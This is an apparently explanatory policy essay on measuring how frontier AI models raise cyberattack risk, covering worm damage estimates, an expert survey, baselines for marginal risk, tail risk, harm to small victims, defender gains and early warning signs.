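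Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms in 2017 did about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) of damage. NotPetya's damage equals about 100 years of losses from the ransomware in SaferAI's example, at $102 million a year. Both worms could have been far worse. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think a worst-case version of either could have cost around $100 billion.

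Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. The attacks came within two months of the leak, which suggests that getting the exploits was the hard part. Halstead and Righetti call them "elite exploits", meaning exploits that work on more than 10 million machines, give the attacker an administrator's control and don't need the victim to click on anything. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines. If AI could supply elite exploits, individuals might do so again.

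The two researchers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey security experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months. They were to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

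In the world with the better AI, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two to five times, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A separate calculation covering only the first major worm gave an increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level groups are, so the figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates. Even so, an increase of $1 billion a year is five times the increase from the state attack in the illustrative example.

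The survey ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, and they can't rule out that a Mythos-level model would qualify if someone released it for download without safeguards. Open-weight models had probably not reached this level by July 2026, when Kimi K3 failed to produce the most serious kind of browser exploit. Elite exploits should be even harder to produce, because a browser exploit can rely on the victim visiting a web page.

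### With no AI, or with the AI already available

All these estimates measure an increase in risk, so they depend on the baseline. SaferAI uses a world without useful AI as its baseline. Many companies compare a new model with models that people can already use.

A good argument supports the companies' approach. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that a model adds very little risk if its capabilities are already cheaply available elsewhere. For example, withholding a model similar to DeepSeek from ransomware gangs that already have DeepSeek would protect almost nobody.

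But small increases add up, as the Berkeley group points out. If each new model is allowed to add 20% to the harm that existing models make possible, five releases can multiply that harm by about 2.5 even though each one passes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to the frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects particularly to judging open-weight models against earlier ones.

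Competition makes this problem worse. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework let the company use "marginal risk increases relative to competitors to justify deployment decisions". If competitors reason the same way, each company can use the others' releases to justify its own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also raises the possibility that companies will measure marginal risk against models they only expect their competitors to release, and behave recklessly because they assume everyone else will.

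Comparing a model with its rivals helps to show whether withholding it would prevent any harm, while comparing today's harm with what it would be without AI shows whether the total has become too high. When the total is too high but the new model adds nothing to it, stronger defences or industry-wide rules would help more than blocking one release.

A regulator could track the total by setting a budget for successive models. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar "risk budget" that limits how much expected harm each component of an AI system may contribute. If the regulator's budget allowed $150 million a year in expected harm above the no-AI baseline, a model that added $20 million might pass early on but would fail once earlier models had added $140 million.

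The no-AI baseline gets harder to estimate every year. SaferAI cites survey data in which the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million between 2024 and 2025. If researchers had kept 2024 as their baseline, that fall could have hidden a real increase in attacks, so they have to estimate what attackers would do today without AI.

### Average harm or the worst case

A certain loss of $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion are quite different for a country, even though their expected harm is equal. Insurers and governments can absorb many moderate losses spread over several years. But if a worm disabled thousands of hospitals and suppliers on the same day, there might not be enough specialists to repair all their systems.

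The risk of a very bad year can also rise by a larger percentage than average harm does. In the illustrative state attack, five groups make a total of ten attempts a year. If each attempt's chance of success rises from 10% to 12%, expected harm goes up by 20%. Three or more successes in a year would cost at least $3 billion. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that happening rises from 7.0% to 10.9%, an increase of more than half.

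A limit on risk has to include a probability, such as a maximum yearly chance of an attack costing more than $10 billion. Models shouldn't be judged by their worst case alone, because almost any capable model could contribute to some imaginable disaster. SaferAI suggests that decision-makers may prefer such a figure to an average, though it acknowledges that experts find extreme events hard to estimate.

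There is also no agreed threshold for a catastrophic loss. Halstead and Righetti note that California's law uses $1 billion, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms above $100 billion. NotPetya would count as a catastrophe under California's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

### Who bears the loss

SaferAI and GovAI count only economic damage, so they give little weight to harm suffered by poor people. In 2024 the FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and similar deception, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. At that rate, it would take about 2.8 million complaints to reach $1 billion in losses. Blackmail over private messages might add little to the total, since the payment may be small and the victim's distress is not counted.

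In the illustrative example, the number of successful attacks on small victims rises more than fivefold, from 100 to 540 a year, but the total cost less than triples because each loss is smaller. A $500,000 loss could close a clinic but would barely affect a bank. A threshold could account for this difference by also limiting the number of victims who lose more than, say, a tenth of their yearly income.

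Consent also matters. Jackson and colleagues point out that the people exposed to these attacks mostly didn't choose the risk, and that the companies that control it don't suffer the harm. A patient whose records are stolen, for example, gains nothing from the revenue a developer earns by releasing a model. This is a reason not to let the developer alone decide how much harm to small victims is acceptable.

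### What defenders gain

SaferAI's models leave out any improvement in defence, partly because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Including it could turn an increase in risk into a decrease. In the illustrative example, if defenders used the same AI to cut the chance of a successful attack on small victims from 6% to 2%, yearly harm would be $90 million, less than the $100 million before AI.

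Ignoring such gains would be unfair, but they are easy to overstate because thousands of the flaws found through Project Glasswing still had no known fix in November 2026. A regulator could give full weight to measured reductions in successful attacks and much less to flaws found.

The gains and losses may also fall on different people. If AI saved large companies $300 million a year but cost small organisations, such as clinics and schools, an extra $170 million, the net $130 million reduction in harm would hide the small organisations' losses. A fairer rule would require help for them, such as free monitoring, before the large companies' savings could count in the model's favour.

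Respondents to the worm survey were asked about giving vetted defenders a model four months before anyone could download it. The median respondents thought this would reduce the risk, as would keeping the model private with safeguards. Several doubted that four months would be enough, and some argued that releasing the model afterwards would undo much of the benefit. Respondents also expected safeguards to stop mainly the less skilled attackers.

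### Warning signs

Waiting to see whether harm increases would work for phishing, which is common, but not for rare attacks. If the yearly chance of a major attack on a power grid were 10%, the chance of three years without one would be 73%. If AI doubled the yearly chance to 20%, three years without an attack would still happen about half the time. For such targets, the useful signs appear before an attack succeeds.

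| Target | Possible warning sign | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Small organisations | Software completes ransom negotiations cheaply enough to make small demands pay | Police and firms that help victims |
| Private individuals | Demands for small sums quote the victim's own messages or photos | Police, banks and victim helplines |
| Hardened companies | In authorised tests, AI agents regularly reach important data before the security team can contain them | Testers and the companies' insurers |
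| Power, water and other critical systems | Defenders find more intruders waiting in control systems, with a similar amount of searching | Operators and national cyber agencies |
| Software on millions of machines | Moderately skilled hackers build elite exploits with AI in a controlled trial | AI developers and government testers |

The search effort matters for critical systems because defenders who look harder will find more intruders, even if the number of intruders hasn't changed. Prices could help check several of the other signs. Jackson and colleagues suggest tracking what criminals charge for AI tools. A steep fall in the price of a complete extortion service would be a bad sign for small organisations.

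Someone also has to search for new kinds of risk after a developer releases a model. When Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve developers in 2025, only Meta had committed to doing so. Public agencies may have to do most of this searching, particularly for open-weight models.

A warning sign is of little use unless somebody has agreed in advance how to respond, and the response should depend on the target. Funding backups and login checks would protect clinics more than restricting the next frontier model. If a trial showed that ordinary hackers could build elite exploits, the developer should keep the model's weights private and give defenders access at once. One trial should be enough, even though it might be a false alarm, because the developer can still publish the weights later but can't recall them once they are out.
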